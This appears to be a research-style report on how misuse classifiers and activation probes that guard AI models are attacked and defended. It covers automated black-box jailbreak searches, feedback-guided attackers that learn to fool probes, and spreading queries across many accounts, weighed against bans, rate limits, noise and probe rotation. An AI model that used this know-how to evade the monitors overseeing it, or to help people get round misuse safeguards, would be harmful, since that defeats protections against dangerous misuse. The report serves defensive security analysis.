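| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best scores in 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

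Anthropic's model scored 0% on these questions before the attack and averaged 25.5% after it. Basic improvements to the prompts raised the average to 68% and the best-of-50 score to 80.4%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty program's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded against these classifiers without access to their internals. According to UK AISI, people had previously spent more than 3,700 hours trying to break the same family of safeguards and had found only one fully successful attack.

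This is the best evidence so far that hiding scores does not by itself protect a detector. UK AISI agrees that the main difficulty is getting started, when the system blocks every attempt, and found that random search failed even against basic classifiers. But a more sophisticated search overcame this difficulty using only accept-or-block answers.

The method took months to develop, although the search itself cost only $330, less than a hundredth of Anthropic's top bounty. UK AISI estimates that a researcher at a leading AI company would need several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. Anthropic's classifiers are meant mainly to stop people with less skill and time.

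The attackers also had two advantages. Their accounts were exempt from bans, which repeated flags would probably have triggered on ordinary accounts. They also used a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to stop the host model from refusing. UK AISI considers the jailbreak a small advantage because such jailbreaks are much easier to find than ways past the classifiers.

Both companies have since developed measures against this particular attack. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers will be enough and recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries. The version of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML bases this recommendation on the relatively large number of flags the search sets off before it succeeds.

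### Google's attacks with and without feedback

Kramár and colleagues at Google tested whether an attacker who learns from decisions does better than one who simply keeps trying. They gave a language model up to 10 turns to disguise a harmful cyber request. After each turn, the attacking model learned whether the prompt had passed the monitor and whether the host model had given a harmful answer. This is slightly more information than a customer gets from seeing only a block.

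They ran this on 100 requests, 20 times each, and compared it with an attacker who repeats the first turn and ignores the feedback. If M of N first turns succeed, the chance of at least one success in T independent tries is

1 − (1 − M/N)^T

If 4 of the 20 first turns succeed, for example, 10 independent tries have an 89% chance of at least one success. On average across the requests, simple repetition did better than learning from feedback at every number of turns above one. The formula probably understates how well repetition works, because it gives a request with no successes in 20 tries a zero chance of success.

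A more elaborate version, in which the attacker also saw successes and failures from other runs, did only negligibly better than repetition. Feedback therefore added almost nothing for this attacker. The paper doesn't specify which monitor supplied the feedback, so we can't tell whether the result applies to probes.

Because feedback helped so little, Kramár and colleagues dropped it from their main test. In their "adaptive red teaming" dataset, the attacker gets a single try at each request, and a separate check confirms that the answer is still harmful. So the 42% of disguised attacks that Google's selected probe missed came from an attacker who got no response to any individual prompt. The attacker did have some information, because an automated search had tuned its general instructions, raising its success rate on a single try from 20% to 26%.

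Google's language-model classifiers also did poorly on this dataset, with Gemini 2.5 Flash missing 21% of the prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro missing 34%. One of the other probes missed only 4%, but it flagged 44% of harmless prompts in the test of very long inputs, which would make it unusable in practice.

The selected probe missed 2.4% of jailbreaks that were already public, compared with 8.6% of plainly worded requests, so the public jailbreaks seem to have made the requests easier to detect. A developer who tested only well-known attacks would have badly overestimated how well this probe works.

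### A probe that an attacker learned to fool

Feedback made a much larger difference in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025), which attacked a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. The probe detects high-stakes conversations, which could lead to serious harm or large benefits, rather than misuse. Its AUROC on held-out datasets was 0.91.

The attacker was a language model that wrote five conversations in each of 20 rounds. A conversation succeeded if the probe rated it low-stakes and a second language model, acting as judge, rated it high-stakes. After each round, the attacker learned which conversations had succeeded and saw the judge's brief reasons for its ratings. These reasons gave the attacker more information than accept-or-block answers alone, but they didn't explain the probe's ratings. Blandfort and Graham don't state clearly whether the attacker also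 saw the probe's scores.

| Attacker | Conversations that fooled the probe, first round | Rounds 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 4% |

In runs of at most 100 conversations, GPT-5 went from fooling the probe occasionally to fooling it most of the time. It learned even faster when asked to find low-stakes conversations that set off the probe, and its success rate on that task rose from 20% to 88%.

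The first-round figures are rough because they come from only about 25 conversations per attacker. Results also varied a lot between runs. Gemma-3-27B succeeded 78% of the time in one run and never in two others. The attackers usually settled on a strategy within three rounds, so a high success rate in later rounds may reflect one weakness used repeatedly.

Feedback may have helped here but not in Google's test for several reasons. GPT-5 could choose any high-stakes topic, so once it found a kind of conversation that the probe missed, it could write many more like it. Google's attacker had to preserve a specific harmful request and also get the host model to answer it. GPT-5 wrote both sides of the conversation, so the host model could not refuse. The attacker model may also matter, since GPT-OSS-120B had the same feedback and did not improve.

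Blandfort and Graham also tried a scenario closer to misuse, in which the user had to be attempting something illegal or unethical. GPT-5 succeeded in 40% of its conversations against a probe on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. This was the lowest rate among the five scenarios, though it comes from a single run.

Blandfort and Graham's threshold was also easier to evade than one a developer could choose. They flagged any score above 0.5 and did not set the threshold to give a particular false positive rate.

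However, lowering the threshold may not help much against a strong attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. The attacks scored 66 points lower on average than the plain versions, and even the highest-scoring attack, at −10.5, was well below the threshold of −5.2.

Some of this probe's apparent performance may also have come from recognizing the style of a dataset. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, but it also separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.79. If a probe relies partly on style, an attacker could try to evade it by changing a prompt's style while keeping the harmful request.

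### Would the automated search work on a probe?

The table sets the main tests side by side. The Google rows describe two stages of the same project.

| System | Type of detector | Attacker's feedback | Queries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's production system | Probe, then language model | API responses | 198,000 in total | One strategy worked on at least six of eight questions |
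| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, tested by UK AISI | Separate model | Flagged or not | 660,000 | Universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, tested by UK AISI | Separate model | Flagged or not | 800,000 | Universal jailbreak |
| Google's monitor, with repeated tries | Not specified | Whether the prompt passed, and whether the answer was harmful | Up to 10 per run | Feedback no better than repetition |
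| Google's selected probe | Probe | None for individual prompts | One per request | Probe missed 42% |
| High-stakes probe attacked by GPT-5 | Probe | Success or failure, with the judge's reasons | Up to 100 per run | Success rose from 8% to 64% |

None of these tests used a large automated search, limited to accept-or-block answers, against a probe. UK AISI's summary describes the targets as separate models that monitor the conversation, but doesn't specify which version of Anthropic's classifiers UK AISI attacked. The summary mentions 3,700 hours of earlier red-teaming, more than twice the total for the probe-based system, so at least some of those hours were spent on older versions.

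The search doesn't seem to depend on the type of detector. It used only accept-or-block decisions, which a probe also produces, and UK AISI presents it as a general method, not a trick that a developer can patch. The bounty on Anthropic's probe-based system is weak evidence against this, because all its participants together made less than a third as many queries as the search used on Anthropic's classifiers.

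However, a probe may be harder to attack separately from the host model because it reads that model's activations. UK AISI could use one jailbreak for the host model and develop another for the classifier, but with a probe, a change meant for one also affects the other. Bailey and colleagues' attacks with real text faced this problem and only partly succeeded.

This link between the model and the probe could also help the attacker. Inputs designed only to get an answer from the model fooled many probes on the hardened versions of Llama 3, but usually did not fool those on the ordinary version. Nobody has published the equivalent experiment for Claude or Gemini, so it is unclear which pattern they would follow.

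In Anthropic's cascade, an input only has to get past the probe to avoid escalation, but the probe would have to score it as less suspicious than many harmless conversations. In the shadow run, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, 110 times the share that the whole system flagged.

A large automated search would probably get past a probe that works alone. Google's selected probe missed 42% of disguised attacks without any search, so an attacker would not face the unbroken run of identical blocks that makes the early stages so difficult. It is much less certain whether the search would beat Anthropic's whole system. A probe combined with a language model is probably harder to fool than either one alone, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a language model overlapped less than those of two language models.

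Later reports do little to settle this. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. But OpenAI's safeguards may not include a probe, so this could be another result about text classifiers.

In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, a more recent Anthropic model (Willison, 2026). He thought the company's classifier work was probably relevant, but did not establish that a probe was responsible. Anthropic described the jailbreak that had led to a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". An attack that works on only one kind of request can thus have serious consequences without counting as a failure in a bounty that asks for universal jailbreaks.

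## What do query limits, bans and changing probes add?

UK AISI's search sent 660,000 queries to Anthropic's classifiers from accounts that were exempt from bans, so the $330 it spent is the cost of a search that the developer doesn't try to stop. A developer can limit how many queries each account sends, ban accounts that set off the detector too often, look for attack patterns across many accounts (batch-level monitoring), or keep changing the detector so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. These measures do little against an attack prepared in private on a stand-in probe.

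### Rate limits

A rate limit slows an attacker's search, but the attacker can offset this by using more accounts. If the limit were 1,000 queries a day, sending 660,000 queries would take 660 days with one account and one day with 660 accounts. The limit also has to be high enough for the heaviest honest customers, such as companies whose software calls the model all day.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million queries a day at their peak from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 a day per account. At that rate, 660,000 queries would take just over five hours, although a search in which each step depends on earlier replies might not run so fast. Anthropic accuses the operators of model extraction (also called illicit distillation), collecting a model's answers to train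 a competing model, rather than of seeking harmful answers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents these claims as allegations, and the only evidence for the numbers is Anthropic's own account.

### Bans, and the honest users they hit

Bans make the search more expensive because the attacker has to replace banned accounts. Suppose that half of the search's 660,000 queries are flagged (an invented share) and that the developer bans an account at its fifth flag. The attacker would then receive 330,000 flags and lose 66,000 accounts. If each account cost a dollar, the cost of the search would rise from $330 to more than $66,000.

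The developer can't make the rule too strict, because honest users also get flagged. In Anthropic's shadow run, the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic. If all of those flags were false alarms, a user who sent 1,000 ordinary queries would get 0.5 flags on average. If flags were also independent of each other, the chance of exactly k flags would be

P(k) = e^(−0.5) · 0.5^k / k!

The chance of getting four or fewer flags is 0.9998, so the chance of getting five or more is about 0.00017. The developer would wrongly ban about 170 out of a million such users.

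But flags aren't independent, because people ask about the same things repeatedly. A biologist who asks one question that the detector flags will probably ask another. Suppose one user in 100 is a biologist whose queries are flagged 1% of the time, and everyone else's are flagged 0.04% of the time, which keeps the average at 0.05%.

| Users (per million) | Average flags in 1,000 queries | Chance of five or more | Wrongly banned |
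|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 biologists | 10 | 97% | About 9,700 |
| 990,000 others | 0.4 | 0.006% | About 60 |

The average flag rate is the same as before, but the rule now bans nearly 60 times as many honest people, almost all of them biologists. The 1% rate is made up, but real flags probably do cluster, since Anthropic warns that ordinary security work can set off its cyber classifier.

Moving the ban to the twentieth flag would lower the number of biologists banned to about 35 of the 10,000. It would also let the attacker collect four times as many flags from each account, reducing the number of accounts needed from 66,000 to 16,500.

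A better rule would use the share of an account's queries that get flagged, since this is 1% for the biologist and 50% for the attacker. The attacker could mix in harmless queries until the share looked normal, but this gets expensive at UK AISI's average price of $0.0005 per query.

| Highest flagged share that escapes a ban | Queries needed to collect 330,000 flags | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 660,000 | $330 |
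| 1%, like the biologist | 33 million | $16,500 |
| 0.05%, like the average user | 660 million | $330,000 |

An attacker would either pad the traffic or use up more accounts, whichever costs less, so the price of an account matters as much as the ban rule.

### How cheap are accounts?

Well-funded attackers seem to be able to get accounts easily. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Much of this access came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. In the Alibaba case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

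Anthropic now tries to identify suspicious accounts that belong to the same organization and ban them together, and it can require users to prove their identity. Both measures make accounts more expensive for attackers and apply regardless of what users ask.

Each account can also send very few requests. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, cites a relay that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. The figures come from Anthropic's September report, which attributes the relay to Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's customers thought they were talking to Kimi, but Moonshot passed their questions to Claude and saved at least some of the answers.

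At the relay's pace, 660,000 queries would take about 22 days. Each account would send only about 123 of them, too few to reach any plausible rate limit.

Bans would stop the search. If half of the queries were flagged and accounts were banned at their fifth flag, the average account would be banned on the second day. All 5,380 accounts would be banned after about 27,000 flags, 8% of what the search needs. The relay could keep going because it carried real customers' questions, few of which presumably set off a classifier. Its figures therefore show how thinly an attacker can spread traffic, but not that a search with many blocked queries would survive.

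Real attackers search for ways past safeguards by trial and error. Anthropic describes a lab that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its internal reasoning. The safeguards stopped the vast majority, and the lab built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. These safeguards protect Claude's reasoning and are unrelated to weapons or hacking, but the trial-and-error method is the same, and 12,000 queries is far fewer than 660,000.

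### What image classifiers taught

Researchers tried to detect attackers' repeated queries long before language models had misuse probes. An attacker who wants an image classifier to mislabel a picture typically sends it many slightly different versions of that picture. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore stored each account's recent queries and raised an alarm when a new query was, on average, too similar to the 50 stored queries closest to it. They counted each alarm as one banned account. Two standard attacks set off averages of 288 and 6,377 alarms before they succeeded, and an attack using the most effective disguise the researchers found still set off 97.

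Storing 100 hours of queries from a user who constantly hit Google's rate limit would have cost at most 14 cents a month. An attacker who wanted to keep a single account would have had to wait for old queries to expire before each alarm. For 97 alarms, that would have taken more than a year.

The earlier detector kept a separate record of queries for each account, so an attacker with many accounts could evade it. Later detectors such as Blacklight compared each query with those from all accounts and rejected queries that were too similar. Spreading an attack over many accounts no longer helped, and standard attacks failed completely against Blacklight.

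Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) broke four of these detectors, including Blacklight, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. Their adapted attacks raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. The attacks used the detectors' rejections to learn how similar two queries could be before a detector reacted. Attackers can therefore study a detector that looks for their searches through its decisions, just as they can study a probe.

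Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this and suggested delaying bans. Suppose the developer carries out a ban only when the account's query count reaches the next power of two, and no account sends more than about a million queries. A ban can then come at only 21 moments, so its timing reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. But the delay also gives the attacker extra queries, and they estimate that a direct attack might need only half as many accounts.

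Feng and colleagues' result shows that passing a test against unadapted attacks is weak evidence that such a detector works, though it doesn't show that these detectors are worthless. Every design also faces a trade-off, because treating more queries as "too similar" catches more attacks but also more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a broad class of these systems. Researchers have kept building them, for example in *AdvQDet* (2024).

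### Can a developer see an attack spread over many accounts?

Khilar's October 2026 paper addresses this question for language models. It is about model extraction, so its results apply only partly to probe evasion.

One of its propositions describes traffic that looks exactly like ordinary users' traffic. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some honest group of accounts behaves just as the attacker's accounts would. Then a monitor that raises a false alarm in at most a share α of honest weeks can catch the attack with probability at most

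α / π

The bound holds because a week with the attack looks the same as an honest week in which the lookalike group appears, so the monitor must react to both equally often. If it reacted more often than α/π, those honest weeks alone would push its false alarm rate above α. With a false alarm rate of 1% and lookalikes in 20% of weeks, the monitor catches at most 5% of attacks. At the same false alarm rate, if lookalikes appear in 1% of weeks or fewer, the bound is 100% or more, so it doesn't limit detection.

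Khilar then ran simulations on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, treating each internet address as an account. In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced honest ones and together sent about 1,640 queries in a week, with no account busier than a typical user. The most robust detector compares the topics each account asks about with recent traffic and looks for accounts that deviate in the same direction, even slightly. The table shows how often it raised an alarm in 17 weeks of data reserved for a final test.

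| What the accounts sent | Weeks with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Questions from a mathematics training set | 100% |
| The same, half replaced by ordinary prompts | 57% |
| Real users' prompts, chosen to be useful but hard to detect | 4% |
| Random real prompts | 0% |
| A standard mathematics test, sent by ten honest accounts | 100% |

Pooling accounts helps, since monitors that checked one account at a time caught essentially nothing in earlier tests. But the pooled detector flagged honest customers who were testing a model as reliably as it flagged the attacker, because it detects a coordinated change of topic regardless of its cause. It also adapts to the activity it monitors, and detection fell from 98% to 32% when the campaign started small and grew during the weeks used to set the alarm threshold.

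The simulated attackers were also unusually easy to detect because they made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, whereas 50 attacker accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught many attackers while keeping false alarms low. The relay would probably be even harder to detect, because it has an endless supply of real users' questions, but Khilar didn't simulate one.

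An attacker searching for a way past a misuse probe has to send queries that the detector blocks, which ordinary users rarely do. A relay used for model extraction doesn't have this disadvantage, because it can send ordinary questions. Large honest groups that collect thousands of flags a day are presumably rare, so the α/π bound gives the attacker little cover. Khilar's detectors looked only at topics, so a developer who can also see flags has a better signal than the one in these tests.

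Even a huge volume of other traffic wouldn't fully hide the flags. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in three months. If someone mixed 330,000 blocked queries into that much ordinary traffic, the flagged share would rise from 0.05% to about 0.27%. A network with many biologists might have a similar share, so the increase would be a reason to investigate, not proof.

Time is a bigger problem. Khilar uses a classic result in statistics to estimate how long a monitor must watch before it can be confident:

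weeks ≈ ln(1/α) / D

Here D measures how different the monitor's weekly scores are with and without the attack (the relative entropy, in nats). If D is 0.5 and the developer accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor needs about nine weeks to detect the attack. That may be acceptable for a campaign lasting months, but a 22-day search would be over by then. A developer therefore needs a signal strong enough to reveal an attack within days, and flags are the obvious candidate.

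The developer can also test a suspected group, as Khilar proposes, by slowing its queries in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether other accounts pick up the work. In simulation, this test took three months and exposed every campaign that shifted its work to other accounts, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

### Does random noise help?

A developer might try to confuse an attacker by adding a random number to the probe's score before comparing it with the threshold. By itself, this can easily make things worse.

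Suppose the threshold is a logit of 0 and a harmful request has a logit of 2. Without noise, the system blocks the request every time. If the developer adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the request passes 2.3% of the time. An attacker who keeps sending the same request then gets through after about 44 tries on average.

The noise also lets an attacker roughly estimate the hidden score from the share of tries that are blocked, as random word choice does for a probe that reads answers. A reworded request with a logit of 1.5 would pass 6.7% of the time, so an attacker could tell which version was closer to passing after about 340 tries of each. Random errors cancel out when the results are averaged, and four times as many tries halve the remaining error.

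Noise makes a single reply unreliable near the threshold. A request with a logit of −0.5 would normally pass, but the noise blocks it 31% of the time. An attacker can cut the error to about 2% by taking a majority vote over 25 tries, but that step then takes 25 times as many queries. If blocked queries also lead to bans, the extra queries could substantially hinder the attacker. Noise is therefore more useful alongside bans than as a replacement for them.

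Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that a deployed defense can be less secure with randomness than without it. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible in defenses meant to withstand attackers with white-box access. Randomness also makes a defense harder to test, so a developer may not notice that it is weak.

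A developer could compute the noise from the request's text and a secret key, so that identical requests always got the same decision. This would stop an attacker from averaging out the noise by repeating a request. But a slightly different wording would get fresh noise, so the attacker could average over near-copies instead, though these would be easy to spot with batch-level monitoring.

A probe's decisions already vary a little without deliberate noise. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and batch size affects how the computer rounds its sums. *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, from September 2026, measured how often these rounding differences change a probe's decision on three open models, by running the same prompts with different batch sizes and number formats.

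| What the probe read | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.076% |
| Generated tokens, all cases | 2.8% |
| Generated tokens, where both runs wrote the same text | 0.12% to 0.15% |
| Generated tokens, where the text differed | 12.9% |

The probes detected sentiment and spam, so the rates for misuse might differ, but the pattern probably carries over because the cause is in the host model. Rounding hardly affects the probe directly. It occasionally changes a word in the answer, which changes the text that follows, so the probe reads different text. In one common number format, changing only the batch size made 25% of answers diverge within the first 20 tokens. The model in these tests always chose the most likely word, so answers would vary more in a service that picks words partly at random.

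Rounding changed about one in 1,300 verdicts for a probe that reads only the prompt, and nearly all of those were close to the threshold, so an attacker can't rely on it to get an obviously harmful request through. But a probe that reads answers is already noisy, and adding noise would give the attacker more noise to exploit.

### Choosing among several probes

Picking a probe at random seems more promising than adding noise, since different probes have different weaknesses. The idea predates language-model probes. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, randomized detectors during both training and use, and reported better resistance to evasion on spam and network-intrusion data. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), the randomness comes from classifiers that use different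 features, so the attacker gets inconsistent replies on inputs where the classifiers disagree.

A developer with several probes gets more protection by running them all and blocking whatever any of them flags than by picking one at random for each query. Suppose there are five probes and an input fools only one of them. With random picking, the input passes 20% of the time, so a few repeats will usually get it through. If all five run, the other four flag the input and it never passes. Running all five takes little extra compute, but it causes more false alarms, up to 0.25% of traffic if each probe wrongly flags a different 0.05%.

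Permanently assigning one probe to each account would prevent an attacker from retrying an input until it meets a different probe. A jailbreak developed on one account might also fail on another, which would make it harder to share or sell. But an attacker with thousands of accounts would have some assigned to each probe and could test against all of them. Running all the probes at once still seems better against that attacker.

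### Replacing the probe on a schedule

A developer can also train a new probe every week or month. If an attacker's progress against the old probe were useless against the new one, they would have to finish the search within one interval. With a search time s and a replacement interval R, and s shorter than R, they would have a working jailbreak for a share

1 − s/R

of the time. At the relay's pace the search takes 22 days, so weekly replacement would defeat it. To finish in seven days at the same pace, the attacker would need about 17,000 accounts. But at the peak speed of the Alibaba campaign, the search would take about five hours, and the attacker would have a working jailbreak for 97% of each week. Replacement therefore depends on something else to slow the search down.

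A fixed schedule lets attackers start right after each change, but replacing the probe at random times sometimes leaves long gaps between changes. If changes came at random and once a week on average, the probe would stay the same throughout 4% of 22-day searches, compared with none under a strict weekly schedule.

The bigger uncertainty is how much of an attacker's progress carries over to a new probe. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, retrained probes caught all the earlier inputs, but the developer had those inputs to train on. A developer who hasn't noticed an attack can only retrain on roughly the same data as before, and the new probe may share the old one's weaknesses. So replacing probes works best when monitoring has already found some of the attacker's queries.

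### Misleading answers

A developer can also hide the decision itself by sending suspected attackers a plausible but useless answer instead of blocking them. Most of the research on this seems to concern model extraction. Khilar cites work on honeypots, which are traps that let an attacker steal something worthless, including Dai and Dong's *Let Them Steal* (2026). Other research changes how the model generates text so that answers collected through many accounts make poor training data. Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for extraction without making them worse for honest customers.

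One report describes degraded results discouraging an attacker. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable and gave up after the safeguards degraded its attempts. Its employees then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the degraded answers were deliberately misleading.

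Decoy answers would make it harder for an attacker searching for a way past a misuse probe to tell when an attempt has worked, which is the most valuable information they get from the search. The attacker would have to judge the quality of each answer instead of just noting that one arrived. This is hard in biology, where both Anthropic and UK AISI needed detailed checklists to grade answers. It's easier in hacking, where an attacker can run the code and see whether it works.

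Harmful requests are so rare that most flagged ones may be innocent, so many of the decoys would go to honest users. A biologist may act on a convincing wrong answer, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere. Sending decoys only to accounts with many flags would mislead fewer honest users, but in the earlier example most of the honest accounts with many flags belonged to biologists.

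## What does secrecy cost, and who should see the probe?

Replacing a probe regularly also limits the damage if someone steals its weights. Theft is a real possibility because the file is easy to copy and many people may handle it. Secrecy disadvantages honest users and anyone who wants to check a developer's claims.

### Leaks and insiders

Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to estimate the resources needed to run a probe. At 16 bits per weight, a probe on every layer of that model would take up about 377 kilobytes, while the model takes up about 54 gigabytes. This difference matters because some defenses against theft work only on large files.

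The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, suggests limiting how fast data can leave any system that holds a model's weights. At one megabyte a second, a thief could copy the probe in less than half a second, compared with 15 hours for Gemma.

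The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people involved, as Kerckhoffs warned. Cunningham and colleagues credit 14 people with building the infrastructure for Anthropic's probes and classifiers, though some of them may not have had access to the weights. If each of 14 people had an independent 1% chance per year of leaking a file or losing it to a hacker, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. The European code's definition of insider threats also covers industrial spies and AI models that have access to sensitive systems.

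A thief who steals only a closed model's probe gains very little, and one who also steals the model can run it without the probe. The most damaging leak may therefore be a list of attacks known to work, which someone could use through an ordinary account.

### Tests that flatter a hidden detector

Secrecy can make a detector look stronger than it is, even to its own developer. If nobody who tests a probe has its weights, a low attack success rate could mean that the probe is good or that the testers needed the weights to evade it.

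Image recognition researchers had a similar problem. The standard attacks relied on the classifier's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine new defenses whose designers claimed they withstood attackers with white-box access. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise unusable. Attacks adapted to work around this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

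Four of the seven defenses were tested on the same collection of small images, with the same limit on how much an attacker could change each pixel. Used alone, these defenses classified between 0% and 9% of the images correctly under the new attacks. A defense that left the gradient usable and trained the classifier on attacks got 47% right under the same conditions.

The result shows that an attack's failure is weak evidence that a defense is strong if the defense happens to block information the attack needs. It doesn't show that secret probes fail, because these attackers had the classifiers' weights, and the gradients were unusable rather than secret. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3, attacks with white-box access often cut probes' recall from 100% to 0%, which suggests how far a probe's apparent strength can exceed its actual strength.

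Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of this problem. One is that attackers who don't use the gradient do better than those who do, even though attackers with the gradient have more information. Only someone with white-box access can make that comparison, so an outsider can't check a secret probe for this sign. Passing all five checks wouldn't rule out the problem either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases, though researchers had begun to treat it as a conclusive test.

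### The case for hiding it anyway

None of this is a reason to publish the weights. Keeping a small file private takes a developer very little effort, and the strongest known attacks on probes require access to both the probe and the host model.

Secrecy also delays attackers, because it forces them to experiment on the real system, where the developer can see them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes months of testing by UK AISI on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags, which would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned. An attacker doing the same work on a private copy of the system would set off no flags.

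A developer can get these benefits without false confidence by testing the probe as though its weights were public and then keeping them private. If the developer tests only against attackers who lack the weights, the results already depend on secrecy, and treating the hidden weights as an extra margin of safety counts that secrecy twice.

### What can a developer do after a leak?

If a probe's weights leak, the developer has to change something when training a replacement, because refitting an ordinary linear probe with the same data, layer and settings would reproduce the leaked weights. The training data is probably the best thing to change, since even similar sets of examples can give different directions for harmfulness.

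Anthropic's experimental probe used about a quarter of the available examples, so a developer with that much spare data could train four probes on separate quarters and keep three in reserve. The four might still share many weaknesses, because all the examples come from the same process.

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published how long it takes to replace a probe, but the training itself should be quick. Suppose the developer has 100,000 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, and one machine can run the host model on 5,000 tokens a second. Collecting the activations would take 11 hours on that machine, or about seven minutes on 100 machines. Fitting a linear probe to them takes little time by comparison.

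Testing the new probe takes longer. A large service could quickly collect enough data to measure the false alarm rate. Measuring a flag rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value takes about 400 flags, or 800,000 exchanges. Resistance to attack is much harder to measure. Anthropic's figure rests on more than 1,700 hours of work by outside testers, which a developer can't repeat in the week after a leak. The replacement would probably go into service with much less testing than the original.

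In the meantime, the developer could bypass the probe and send all traffic to the second classifier. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, and the second classifier accounts for nearly all of the system's added computation. If escalated exchanges are about as long as others, checking everything would raise the added computation about 18-fold, from about 1% to about 18%. That is a large increase but possible for a few weeks, since an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23%.

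Some weaknesses take longer to fix than others. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, because patching that jailbreak alone would not have stopped similar ones.

### Users who are blocked by mistake

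When Claude's classifier blocks a biologist's harmless question, the biologist doesn't learn which passage caused the block or how close the question was to passing. This may happen to scientists more often with probes, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their experimental probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

The biologist doesn't know what went wrong, so they will naturally reword the question and try again. To the developer, this looks a lot like an attacker's search. Every failed attempt adds a flag to the account, so secrecy can push honest users towards a ban even as it slows attackers.

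A detailed explanation would help attackers as much as biologists, but an appeal to a human reviewer would reveal much less. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, flags 0.05% of them, and receives an appeal for one flag in 50. That makes 100 appeals a day, which two or three people could handle at ten minutes each. The user would get a decision and perhaps an exemption, without seeing a score. An attacker could appeal too, but human review would be too slow for a search that needs thousands of replies.

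Advance approval, which Anthropic offers to security professionals, helps only people who know they will need it. No developer seems to have published how many blocked users complain, or how many of those who complain are right.

### Results that outsiders can't reproduce

Researchers can apply Anthropic's published method to an open model, but they can't check the paper's numbers. The 1.4% attack success rate for the experimental probe depends on a private host model, private weights and about 7,000 private exchanges.

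When Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a classifier, they chose the weighting that performed best on the same attacks they used to report the result. This tends to make a combination look better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small here, because an equal weighting did almost as well. A check would still be useful, but it would require new attacks and access to the system.

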